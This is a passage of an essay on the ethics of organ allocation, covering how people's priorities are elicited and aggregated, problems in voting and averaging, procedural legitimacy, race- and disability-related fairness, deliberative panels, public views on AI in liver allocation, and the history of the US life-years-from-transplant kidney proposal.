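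A changed answer may not matter much if the two patients have almost equal claims, but some people's whole pattern of weights seemed to shift. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the 153 people whose answers and models were both less stable than the median with the 147 who were more stable on both. One method of predicting individuals' choices was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. With GPT-2, an old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Predictions for the unstable group also tended to get worse as the answers used for training got older. A newer model might do better overall, but an answer that depends on how tired somebody is would still be hard to predict.

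If a person gives the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Thursday, it isn't obvious which answer should shape the rule. Thursday's answer is better if the person has thought more about the choice, but worse if they have stopped paying attention. People with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were bored. We can't tell which from their choices alone. Asking for their reasons would help, although having to explain might lead them to change their minds again.

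### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) argues against asking people to choose between patients, because such choices mix up ends and means. Someone might favour the sicker of two patients to reduce deaths on the waiting list, without knowing whether a rule that favours sicker patients would do so. The analytic hierarchy process, which the US network used to help set the weights in its lung allocation policy, has the same problem because it asks people to compare patients' attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues instead ask people what they want the whole system to achieve, then use a computer to search for a policy that achieves it.

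Each question in their study of heart transplants compared the results of two imaginary policies. In one example, policy A added 9.7 years of life per donor heart and policy B added 10.4. Among patients who didn't get a heart, 53.5% survived a year on the list under A and 67.4% under B. But A gave hearts to 62.6% of patients from disadvantaged communities, compared with 57.2% under B. Respondents also saw how many patients got a heart within a year, how many of the patients who are biologically hard to match got one, and how far the hearts travelled. They could choose A, B or "too close to call". The software used each person's earlier answers to choose questions that would narrow down how much weight they might give each result. People needed about 40 questions on average.

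| Result of the policy | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Hard-to-match patients who get a heart | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Disadvantaged patients who get a heart | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

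These weights come from only 26 people, all from academic communities and 14 of them with doctorates. Another 22 people started but did not finish. The results are therefore weak evidence of what patients, transplant staff or the general public want. The 26 respondents also differed widely. The standard deviation of the weight for hard-to-match patients is larger than the mean, and no weight can be below zero, so a few respondents probably cared a great deal about these patients while most cared very little.

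The weights also make sense only alongside the ranges people saw. Years of life ran from 5 to 22 and survival from 50% to 100%. Dividing each weight by its range makes one extra year worth 0.37 / 17, or about 0.022, and one percentage point of survival worth 0.28 / 50, or about 0.0056. On the average weights, an extra year per donor heart is worth about four percentage points of survival on the list.

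Zilberstein and colleagues then used US records from the first three months of 2019 to train a policy to maximize value according to these average weights, and tested it on the rest of that year. In simulation, it achieved 95% of the value that a planner with perfect foresight could have achieved, compared with 66% for current US policy. The predicted gain per heart rose from 4.53 years to 10.10, and disadvantaged patients got more transplants, but hearts travelled an average of 731 miles instead of 610.

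The improvement is large, although the years of life are estimates from a statistical model. Both ratios also measure success by the values of the 26 respondents, which the experts who wrote the current policy weren't trying to maximise. A much simpler policy, giving each heart to whoever would gain the most years, reached 0.92, so most of the improvement came from maximising the years gained. Taking account of the respondents' other values added 0.03, largely by helping disadvantaged patients.

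A linear model worked fairly well in this study, despite the doubts that the kidney interviews raise. When people answered ten more questions each, their estimated weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. For the thirteen people who had also explained some of their choices in writing, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers, while the best language model, which was also given those explanations, predicted 79.2%. The difference is four answers out of 130, so it doesn't prove that people think in weights. The linear model may have worked here just because statistics about a policy are easier to add up than the claims of two patients.

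### Who counts, and for how much

Zilberstein and colleagues combined their respondents' weights by taking the mean, and note that this is only one of many possible methods. An invented case shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose a transplant network asks 65 clinicians and 35 patients how to divide the weight between benefit and urgency. Every clinician gives benefit 0.7, and every patient gives it 0.2. If each person counts equally, the weight on benefit is

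(0.65 × 0.7) + (0.35 × 0.2) = 0.525.

If each group counts equally, the average is (0.7 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.45. Suppose two candidates need the same liver. Hugo scores 8 for benefit and 4 for urgency, and Iris scores 4 for benefit and 8 for urgency.

| Who counts equally | Weight on benefit | Hugo's score | Iris's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 0.525 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Each group | 0.45 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

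Hugo gets the liver if the network counts people, and Iris gets it if the network counts groups, even though each person's moral views are the same either way.

Neither method is neutral. Counting people gives more power to those who answer the survey, which clinicians may find easier to do than very sick patients. If the network counts groups instead, the result depends on who defines them. For example, if surgeons and nurses were separate groups, the average would be (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.53, and Hugo would win again. The network therefore has to decide how much say patients should have before it can find out what "the community" thinks.

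The combined rule also depends on how each person's weights are scaled. Suppose one person cares only about benefit and another cares equally about benefit and urgency. Benefit gets 75% of the combined weight if each person's weights must add up to 1, but about 71% if the squares of those weights must add up to 1, which Zilberstein and colleagues also consider. Lund had a similar problem when she compared the stakes on different moral theories, and there is no natural unit for comparing people either.

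### What an average hides

In the invented case, nobody wanted the average of 0.525, which is lower than every clinician wanted and more than twice what every patient wanted. The network would have got the same figure if all 100 people had agreed on it, so anyone who saw only the average could not tell that patients objected.

A minority can also win fewer decisions than its size would suggest. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies a method of averaging people's weights that other researchers had proposed for self-driving cars. It considers two groups, each united in its views, and looks only at the cases on which they disagree. A minority of 35% can get its way in fewer than 35% of these cases.

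In their model, an arrow represents each group's weights. The arrows are the same length, and a wider angle between them means more disagreement. The average points between the two arrows, closer to the majority's. If the arrows are at right angles, the average is about 28 degrees from the majority's arrow, and the minority gets its way in 28/90, or about 31%, of disputed cases. If the arrows are 150 degrees apart, the minority's share falls to about 18%.

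This problem should often be mild in organ allocation. If two groups agree that urgency and benefit both count in a patient's favour, and disagree only about how much weight each deserves, their arrows can't be more than 90 degrees apart. The problem would be more serious if one group wanted to favour patients for a characteristic that the other counted against them.

Exaggeration is probably a bigger worry. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) warns that people with conflicting aims may misreport their ethical priorities. If the 35 patients in the invented case say benefit should count for nothing, the per-person average weight on benefit falls to 0.455 and Iris gets the liver. If the clinicians respond by saying only benefit should count, it rises to 0.65 and Hugo gets the liver. Feffer and colleagues found that there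 isn't always a point where neither group would gain by changing its answer. When there is one, the majority wins every disputed case.

If there is only one weight to set, using the median would remove the reason to exaggerate. But the median here is 0.7 whatever the patients say, so their views have no effect. Another option is to draw one person at random and use that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and patients get their way about 35% of the time. But a new draw for each liver could treat identical patients differently, as Lund's lottery among theories could.

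*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) examines rules that aim to give groups a fair share of influence over a series of decisions. In a small experiment on dilemmas about self-driving cars, a single model trained on everyone's answers seemed biased towards majority opinions. Sharing influence over time could work for a board that settles many policy questions. For example, patients' views might prevail on waiting time and clinicians' views on how to measure benefit. Sharing influence this way is much harder to defend for individual organs, because a patient could die just because they needed a heart in a week when it was the other group's turn to decide.

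### Voting on principles

A committee could avoid weights and vote. Suppose its three members rank three allocation principles as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Sickest first | Greatest benefit | Longest wait |
| Beth | Greatest benefit | Longest wait | Sickest first |
| Carl | Longest wait | Sickest first | Greatest benefit |

Amir and Carl prefer sickest first to greatest benefit. Amir and Beth prefer greatest benefit to longest wait. But Beth and Carl prefer longest wait to sickest first, so the majority's preferences go round in a circle, even though each member's ranking is coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has a lot of power, because the order of the votes determines which rule wins. If the chair holds a vote between sickest first and greatest benefit, and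 then puts the winner against longest wait, longest wait will win.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't limited to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a procedure that would turn individual rankings into a group ranking and meet these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
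- If every member prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- No single member's preferences always prevail.
- How the group ranks any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure can meet all five when there are three or more options and more than one member.

The Borda rule, which Lund used for theories that only rank patients, fails the last condition. Suppose a committee of five uses it to choose between Hugo, Iris and a third patient, Jonas. Three members rank them Hugo, Iris, Jonas, and two rank them Iris, Jonas, Hugo. A patient gets one point each time a member ranks another patient lower, so Iris gets 7, Hugo 6 and Jonas 2, and Iris should get the liver. Then Jonas becomes too ill for surgery, and Hugo beats Iris by three votes to two. A defender of the rule could say that two members had ranked Hugo last of three, which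 suggested that they strongly opposed him, and that this information was lost when Jonas was removed. But it would be hard to explain to Iris why she should lose the liver because Jonas became too ill.

Groups can still make fair decisions despite the theorem. Circles can't arise if the members' views fall along a single line, for example from those who care most about urgency to those who care most about benefit, and each member likes a rule less the further it is from their own position. The theorem also applies only to procedures that use rankings, so committees can escape it by using grades or numerical weights. Arrow left out how strongly people feel because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Averaging weights requires the kind of assumption he was trying to avoid, that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's.

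### Voting on reasons

Committees usually have to give reasons for their rules, and majority votes on those reasons can also contradict each other. Suppose three members are deciding whether past heavy drinking should lower a patient's priority for a liver. They all agree that it should if and only if drinkers are responsible for their drinking and responsibility should affect priority.

| Member | Are drinkers responsible? | Should responsibility affect priority? | Should drinking lower priority? |
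|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emil | Yes | No | No |
| Fay | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's judgements are consistent, the committee's are not, because a majority accepts each of the two reasons for lowering drinkers' priority but a majority also opposes lowering it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2001) proved more generally that no procedure can always turn consistent individual judgements into consistent group judgements if it gives members an equal say and treats every proposition in the same way.

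The committee could vote on the two reasons and accept whatever follows. Drinking would then lower a patient's priority, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. Emil would also have a motive to lie. If he says that drinkers aren't responsible, the first reason loses its majority and he gets the rule he wants.

The committee could instead vote only on the rule. That respects what most members want for drinkers, and it may be good enough for a single urgent decision. It works less well for a national policy, because officials will need the reasons to decide about smokers, or about patients who stopped taking their medicines. The committee will also have to answer people who lose out. If a patient who never drank asks why a former heavy drinker got the liver, the committee would have to say that Emil thinks responsibility is irrelevant, Fay thinks drinkers aren't responsible, and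 most members disagree with each of them.

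## What makes a rule legitimate to people who reject its moral basis?

Suppose a transplant network counts everybody's views equally, gives benefit a weight of 0.525 and offers the liver to Hugo. Iris could complain that the weight is wrong. She could also complain that the network had no right to set it, which is a complaint about legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make a binding decision, and in the sociological sense if people believe that it has that right.

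A network can have the public's trust without being legitimate, or the reverse. If it kept its formula secret, people might trust it only because they didn't know what it was doing. If it consulted widely and explained its decisions, one well-publicised death could still turn the public against it. A legitimate decision can also be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a fair trial, whose verdict people can accept as legitimate even if they think it is mistaken. Iris could see the network's decisions the same way, but she needs a reason to accept them as legitimate.

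### Justifying a rule to everybody

Public reason liberals, such as the political philosopher John Rawls, hold that a government may enforce a law only if it can justify the law to every reasonable person. This condition, called the public justification principle, doesn't require a government to enforce every law that meets it.

Supporters of public justification disagree about which reasons count. Suppose one person supports a lottery for hearts because it leaves the outcome to God, and another supports it because it gives every patient an equal chance. Convergence liberals would accept both reasons. Consensus liberals would ignore the first, because they count only reasons that all reasonable people give some weight.

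If every reasonable person had to think a rule was the best one, no rule would pass and nobody would get an organ. Many public reason liberals therefore require only that each reasonable person find the rule better than having none. Persad and colleagues reject sickest first, but they would presumably prefer a national list that ranks liver patients by urgency to no list. Another way to get agreement is to be strict about who counts as reasonable. But if only people with the correct moral theory count, the principle adds nothing to that theory.

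### How far moral uncertainty supports public justification

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, ask whether uncertainty about which moral theory is right is a reason for governments to follow this principle. They assume that the best response to this uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

They begin with an argument they find in outline in Rawls and Gerald Gaus. Suppose that, for every law, at least one reasonable person correctly judges whether it is justified. Then a government that never overrides a reasonable person's objection will never enforce an unjustified law.

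Barrett and Schmidt find two faults in this argument. It covers the mistake of enforcing bad laws but leaves out the mistake of failing to enforce good ones. If a new allocation rule would save 200 more patients a year, blocking it because one person objects is not the safe choice. The argument also leaves out how serious each mistake would be.

To repair it, they need reasons to think that enforcing a law over reasonable objections usually carries the greater risk. One reason is that a reasonable person's objection is some evidence that the law is wrong. Another is that public reason liberals might be right that imposing such a law is disrespectful, or damages trust and stability. Reasonable people's objections carry no weight in some theories, but they don't count in a law's favour in any plausible one. Someone who is unsure should therefore count them at least slightly against the law.

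Barrett and Schmidt similarly argue that many theories require a special justification for coercion, while none requires one for failing to coerce. This is less helpful for organ allocation, because refusing Iris a liver doesn't force her to do anything, and surgeons would still have to choose somebody if there were no rule. But the law forbids her to buy a liver, so the network controls most of her chances of getting one and owes her an account of how it uses that control.

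Their remaining reason is that the bar is low. If a law can't clear even a low bar, some reasonable person probably thinks it is terrible, so enforcing it carries a real risk of doing something terrible. A low bar also blocks fewer good laws. Their example has two reasonable people and three possible laws. The table below adapts it to organs and adds numbers, with 0 for a disaster, 6 for an acceptable rule and 10 for an excellent one. The last column gives each person's view a credence of 0.5.

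| Option | First person | Second person | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed rule | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Benefit only | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Urgency only | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The mixed rule is neither person's favourite, but it is the only one both can accept, and it has the highest expected choiceworthiness. These two tests can give different results. If both people scored the mixed rule at 4, it would still be the only rule that neither thought disastrous, but either one-sided rule would have higher expected choiceworthiness.

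Barrett and Schmidt conclude that uncertainty can't support public justification as a strict rule. Suppose a tax on meat would prevent a huge amount of animal suffering, but some reasonable people reject it because they think animals have no moral status. Farms kill more than 100 billion animals a year, so even someone who sees only a 5% chance that factory farming is wrong should find it disastrous in expectation. Laws that protect future generations or people in other countries raise the same problem, because people also disagree about whether those groups' interests count at all.

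A public reason liberal could reply that anyone who gives animals no moral weight is unreasonable, but Barrett and Schmidt reject this reply because serious philosophers give animals no weight and might be right. They also consider counting people as reasonable only if they have some moral doubt and take the stakes into account. But many people follow the theory they find most convincing, and a "public" that excluded them might consist mainly of academic philosophers.

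They decide instead that public justification matters a great deal, but that very high stakes can override it. It counts for more when more people object and when their objections are stronger. This view suits organ allocation fairly well. Most people who disagree about how to weigh urgency against benefit think that both count, so a rule that combines them has a good chance of being tolerable to nearly everyone. Personal responsibility is harder, since people disagree about whether it should count at all.

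But many different rules would meet such a low standard. Most people would probably consider ranking by urgency, ranking by benefit and most mixtures of the two better than having no rule. The network can use public justification to avoid a rule that some patients would find intolerable, but not to choose between weights of 0.45 and 0.525.

### Whose credences could a public body use?

A government has no mind, so it isn't obvious what its credences are. Barrett and Schmidt describe three possibilities without choosing between them. The argument could apply to individuals one at a time, with each judging the policy by their own credences. It could use only the credences that a rational person might have. Or it could treat the spread of opinion in a population as if it were one person's uncertainty, so that a theory with 30% support gets a credence of 0.3.

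None of these settles which weights a network should use. If the officials use their own credences, Iris's chances depend on who sits on the board. If they use rational credences, they will probably have a range. Hugo comes first whenever benefit has a weight above 0.5, so a range from 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't settle who gets the liver. Using the spread of opinion seems more democratic, but a theory's popularity isn't the same as its probability of being right, and the network would still have to decide whose opinions to include.

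The board could still use a range to look for a rule that does tolerably well across all of it, and to tell the public which choices the range leaves open. The board would then need a fair way to make those choices.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, the philosopher who defended priority for the young, worked with James Sabin on such a process. As Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, puts it, establishing a fair process is easier than agreeing on principles. Health authorities in several countries have used their framework since the late 1990s. It has four conditions:

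- Publicity: the public can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can agree are relevant.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision makers can revise it.
- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation ensures that the other conditions hold.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes "fair-minded" people as wanting to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another. In Iris's case, the network would publish its weights and explain them. She could argue that the formula underestimates the danger of her disease, and a regulator would make sure somebody considered her argument. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* explains that Daniels and Sabin expect such a process to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected. They also intend it as an account of what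 makes decisions legitimate.

Critics object that the process doesn't settle much. Fair-minded people can agree that benefit and urgency are both relevant, so the network could meet all four conditions with either weight. In *Justice and procedure*, Rid objects that Daniels doesn't make clear how following the process makes a decision fair. Daniels might mean that a good process tends to find the fairest rule, but we would need some way to recognise that rule. Or he might mean that whatever the process produces is fair, which is plausible for a choice between two defensible weights but not for a rule that excludes disabled people.

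The relevance condition also brings back the moral disagreement that the process was supposed to avoid. On the committee that voted about past drinking, Dina thought responsibility should affect a patient's priority and Emil didn't, yet both could sincerely want terms they can justify to others. The chair could declare one of them unfair-minded, but that would settle the moral question by definition. *The ethical canary* reports that critics find "relevant" too indeterminate, and that some object to excluding certain kinds of reason. It adds that people can reasonably disagree about procedures too. For example, patients might want votes on the committee, while clinicians might think it's enough for patients to be heard.

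These objections show that the four conditions aren't sufficient, but the conditions are still worth having. Without publicity, Iris couldn't find out why she lost, and without appeals she could do nothing about a mistake. A network that refused her both would have a weak claim to her acceptance, even if its weights happened to be right.

### Testing public opinion against moral theory

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a process with more moral content. It adapts Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares judgements about particular cases with general principles and revises one or the other until they fit. The collective version starts from the public's judgements and tests them against several moral theories.

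Researchers first check that the public's answers don't change with the wording or order of the questions, that people understood the facts and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Then a group that might include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, doctors and members of the public asks which moral theories support each preference. The more theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy, so the group doesn't have to decide which theory is true.

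The method gives its clearest answer on whether to save more people or fewer. In one survey, 107 of 109 people would rescue five people rather than one, and the other two would toss a coin. Utilitarians would also save the five. Contractualists who follow Rawls ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would turn out to be. They would save the five too, because that policy gives everyone a 5/6 chance of survival, while a coin toss gives only 1/2. Strict egalitarians would toss the coin, but their view has little support from the public or from the other theories.

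In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) describes a procedure for allocating ventilators that he and Dominic Wilkinson designed with this result in mind. The first step is compulsory and favours patients whose chance of survival a ventilator would raise most and who would need it for the shortest time. If ten patients would each have a 20% chance of survival with a ventilator, ten others would each have an 80% chance, and all would die without one, treating the second group saves about eight people instead of two. A community could then choose further steps, such as a lottery or priority by age. The length-of-use criterion has no real counterpart for organs, since a transplanted heart doesn't become free for the next patient.

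Relying on agreement between theories has two problems. First, utilitarianism and this kind of contractualism aren't very independent of each other. Savulescu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people who don't know which person they will be often choose as utilitarians would. Second, the result can depend on which theories the group includes, much as Dr Lund's favourite theory depended on how she counted the theories. Scanlon's contractualism, which doesn't add up people's complaints, might give a different answer.

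The other problem is that Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no method for handling a popular preference that some moral theories support and others reject. Treating the sickest patients first is an example. It was popular with the Swiss public and prioritarians can defend it, but utilitarians often reject it.

### What a majority may not decide

The method gives clearer answers about prejudice. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare. Participants tended to favour people of high social status over people of low status, women over men, and people of a healthy weight over overweight people. Savulescu and colleagues would ignore the preference for women, however popular, because utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism all reject it. They say the same of preferences for one's own ethnic or religious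 group.

Another reason for the limit is that a majority vote has authority only among people who count as equals. A network that ranked patients lower for their race, sex or religion would deny that they were equals, so it could hardly tell them to accept the result because they had been outvoted. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right can also accept this limit without giving up much, since those characteristics have no value in themselves under any serious theory.

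Disability is more difficult. In the surveys that Savulescu and colleagues discuss, people consistently preferred to save non-disabled patients over disabled ones, even when the disability was mild. A utilitarian might agree if disability reduces well-being. But most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they were disabled, and many disabled people are highly satisfied with their lives. The public's preference may therefore rest on a factual mistake or on prejudice.

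Savulescu would take permanent unconsciousness into account in allocating organs, but sees a strong case for equal consideration of people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. He leaves many other disabilities in a "grey zone". How disability is treated matters for children with Down syndrome, about half of whom are born with heart defects. A study of major US children's transplant centres found only 26 children with the condition who had joined the list for a heart between 1992 and 2020. Their results were comparable to those of other children, which shows that the diagnosis alone is a poor reason to refuse a transplant, although the 26 were a selected group and other children with the condition might do differently.

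Savulescu thinks it is probably unlawful in many countries to deny these children an equal chance because of their expected quality of life. He cites the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life and forbids discrimination in the rights it guarantees. But a legal ban is easy to get around. During the pandemic, British doctors worried that age limits for ventilators would be unlawful, so they instead used "frailty", which the law didn't protect. Savulescu calls frailty a stand-in for chance of survival, length of survival and quality of life.

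A disability should therefore not lower a patient's priority unless good evidence shows that the patient would benefit less from the organ, and public dislike or pity shouldn't count as evidence. People still dispute whether a lower quality of life counts as a smaller benefit. The public can have more say over how age counts than over race or sex, because serious theories differ on age. Even so, a German government commission on driverless cars prohibited distinctions by age, sex, and physical or mental condition.

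### Repairing a race-based rule

A network can limit discrimination without always ignoring race. American patients with advanced kidney disease can start accumulating waiting time once their kidney function falls below 20 on a standard scale. Doctors usually estimate this from a blood test, and the older equations included race in a way that could overestimate Black patients' kidney function. Black patients could therefore start accumulating time later than others with equally poor kidneys. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner if the equation left race out.

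In June 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for new patients. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out, this did not help Black patients who were already waiting. A policy that took effect in 2023 then required kidney programmes to apply to have these patients' lost waiting time restored.

HealthDay (2026) reported that 21,119 candidates had their waiting times adjusted between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years and the mean was about 2.4 (51,061 years in total), so some people gained far more than the median. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the policy and found an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Rates for Black candidates then fell slowly, but at the same pace as everyone else's, so the decline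 doesn't suggest that the benefit wore off.

The researchers found no significant change for other candidates. Some may still have lost places, since moving one patient up a list moves others down. But any who did had been ahead partly because the old test was wrong, and they had no claim to keep that advantage.

The repair also missed people at one transplant centre, where *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* counted 274 eligible Black patients. Of these, 109 got waiting time back, while 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. Some of the others had already received a transplant, and nine had died.

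The correction took race into account only to undo the effects of an earlier use of race. Someone who thinks waiting time is a bad basis for allocating kidneys can still accept that, if it is used, it should be counted from the same point for everybody. Corrections like this may be easier to justify to people who reject a rule's moral basis than the rule itself.

### What a deliberative panel can settle

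A deliberative panel gives a small, varied group information and time before asking for its recommendations, whereas opinion surveys record what people think before they have heard the arguments. Edwards, Bentley and colleagues (2023) ran what they believe was the first deliberative panel on changing the rules for allocating deceased donors' kidneys, and describe it in *Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria*.

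In late 2021, a panel of 32 people in Canada met online for five two-hour sessions to consider epitope compatibility, a more precise way to match kidney donors and patients by their immune markers. The panel was selected from 239 people who expressed interest after invitations went to 35,000 households. Its members read a booklet and questioned a kidney specialist, a bioethicist, an Indigenous elder and a transplant recipient. Better matching should make transplanted kidneys last longer, but patients with unusual markers could wait much longer than under Canada's existing system, which gave priority mainly to waiting time.

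| Recommendation | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the new matching to the existing criteria | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Give it high, but not absolute, priority | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Include safeguards or flexibility to promote fairness | 28 | 0 | 3 |
| Allow less well-matched kidneys for people in serious decline | 23 | 3 | 1 |
| Make deteriorating health a priority | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Make quality of life a priority | 11 | 12 | 7 |

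The panel agreed most when its recommendations were vague. Almost everyone wanted safeguards, but support fell as members tried to specify what these should protect. They discussed a maximum waiting time and decided against recommending one. Some thought experts should work out the details, but those details include how much weight to give each factor, which is a moral choice.

The panel was more useful on how to change a rule. Members worried that patients near the top of the list would suddenly drop, and 25 voted for a transition period, with none against. All 29 who voted on monitoring wanted the network to assess the results at least every five years and publish them, good or bad. Both measures are close to what Daniels and Sabin would require, and people can support them whether they favour allocation by benefit or by waiting time.

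Edwards and colleagues warn that the panel may not represent Canada. They excluded anyone who had kidney disease or was close to someone who did, so that personal experience wouldn't dominate the discussion. This made the panel more impartial, but a patient who waits longer because of its advice could fairly object that nobody with kidney disease had a vote. Patients did help prepare the materials and spoke to the panel. A network could hold a separate panel of patients and publish both sets of recommendations.

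### Would the public accept AI in the process?

An AI decision system has to be acceptable as well as accurate. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 UK adults for *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* They found that 69.2% considered AI acceptable in liver allocation, compared with 84.3% in medicine generally.

Most respondents expected AI to be more consistent (89%) and less biased (82%) than humans, but 73.3% thought it was less likely to consider the details of individual cases, and 61.6% thought it would dehumanise healthcare. Fear of dehumanisation was the best predictor of opposition. Most (87.2%) also wanted a transplant committee to be able to override the AI.

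The respondents cared more about accuracy than about understanding how a decision was made. This is a weak reason to relax the publicity condition, because someone filling in a survey may need an explanation less than a patient who has just missed out on a donor liver. The respondents were divided on whether AI should learn from past human decisions (40.7%) or follow objectives that people set (34.9%). Learning from past decisions could preserve old biases, and patients can challenge explicit objectives more easily.

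The sample was small, and the answers were first impressions. The survey didn't include a choice between AI and a human committee, and it took place before ChatGPT became popular, so attitudes may have changed. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues suggest that public support, if other studies confirm it, would give this use of AI democratic legitimacy. Public support would help with acceptance, but a favourable survey doesn't authorise anyone to decide, and it gives Iris no way to appeal.

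### Allocation disputes and the supply of donors

A network might worry that an unpopular rule will discourage donation and lead to more deaths. In the same survey, 10.5% of people agreed that they would be less likely to donate if AI helped to allocate livers, and 72.7% disagreed. If a tenth of donors withdrew, the loss would be about four times the 2.5% fall in deceased donors in the United States in 2025. But people don't always do what they say in surveys, and Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that some of that 10.5% might not have donated anyway.

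The American fall in 2025 is not evidence about allocation. HealthDay (2026) reported in January that thousands of people had left donor lists after news that staff had nearly removed organs from patients who still showed signs of life. Staff stopped those procedures, but the reports gave people a reason to fear for their own safety as donors. The network couldn't ease that fear by balancing urgency and benefit better. A person could also trust hospitals to declare death correctly and still think the waiting list favours the rich.

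Researchers could test whether allocation disputes reduce donation by tracking donor registrations and families' consent before and after a well-publicised rule change, in a period without a scandal over organ recovery. If the effect were large, a network would have a reason to prefer a rule that donors liked, since more organs would save more patients, but this would not justify giving in to donors who wanted their own ethnic group to come first.

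## What happened when transplant systems tried to maximise benefit?

The United States once came close to ranking kidney patients largely by how many years of life a transplant would add, and Britain has used a similar idea for livers since 2018. Both schemes started from the principle of greatest benefit, but older patients stood to lose from the American plan, while the complaints in Britain came mostly from younger patients.

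### Life years from transplant

In the early 2000s, US kidney policy ranked patients mainly by waiting time. Some long-lasting kidneys therefore went to people who died while the kidney still worked, and some younger patients outlived a poorer kidney and needed another. In 2004 the board of OPTN, the national transplant network, told a committee to consider ranking patients by the years of life they would gain from a transplant.

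The committee called its measure "life years from transplant", or LYFT:

LYFT = expected survival with the transplant − expected survival on dialysis

OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) gives the example of a 55-year-old with diabetes who would typically live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 without one, a gain of 3.6 years. The full calculation multiplied years on dialysis by 0.8, because studies had found that patients' quality of life was lower on dialysis. The 4.0 years then count as 3.2, and the gain rises to about 4.4, or somewhat less if the new kidney fails and the patient returns to dialysis.

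This adjustment for quality of life oddly gives the most help to the patients who can best survive without a transplant. It adds two years to the score of someone who could live ten years on dialysis, but only 0.4 years to the score of someone who would die within two.

In 2007 the committee presented a version that ranked patients for the better kidneys almost entirely by LYFT. It produced more years of life than any other system the committee reviewed, but gave far fewer transplants to older people. Patients also wanted their priority to rise as they waited, and some people warned that those with low scores might lose hope and stop dialysis. The 2008 version therefore added time on dialysis:

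score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis

Here D is the kidney's quality, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Patients whose immune systems would reject many donors' kidneys got up to four extra points. LYFT had 80% of the weight for the best kidneys and none for the worst. The committee stopped at 80% because young patients who could get an excellent kidney at once might not look for a living donor, whose kidney would usually last longer. Living donation to children had already fallen after an earlier rule gave them priority for kidneys from young donors.

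Even this version would have moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones. In the committee's simulation, the share going to people aged 18 to 34 rose from 12.9% to 21.6%, while the share fell from 37.8% to 29.5% for those aged 50 to 64 and from 12.2% to 8.5% for those over 65. The share going to African Americans, who had often done badly under earlier rules, rose from 32.5% to 37.7%.

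The official reason for dropping LYFT was its complexity. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), critics said that it used too many variables and that a patient's rank could change so much between offers that hospitals wouldn't know whom to keep ready for surgery. A simpler formula could fix those problems, but it wouldn't resolve the objection of an older patient who thought that seven years on dialysis should count for more than somebody else's longer future.

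### Age and the law

The committee then considered a much simpler proposal from 2011, which would have offered most kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that the 2011 plan could violate the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which restricts the use of age in programmes that receive federal money.

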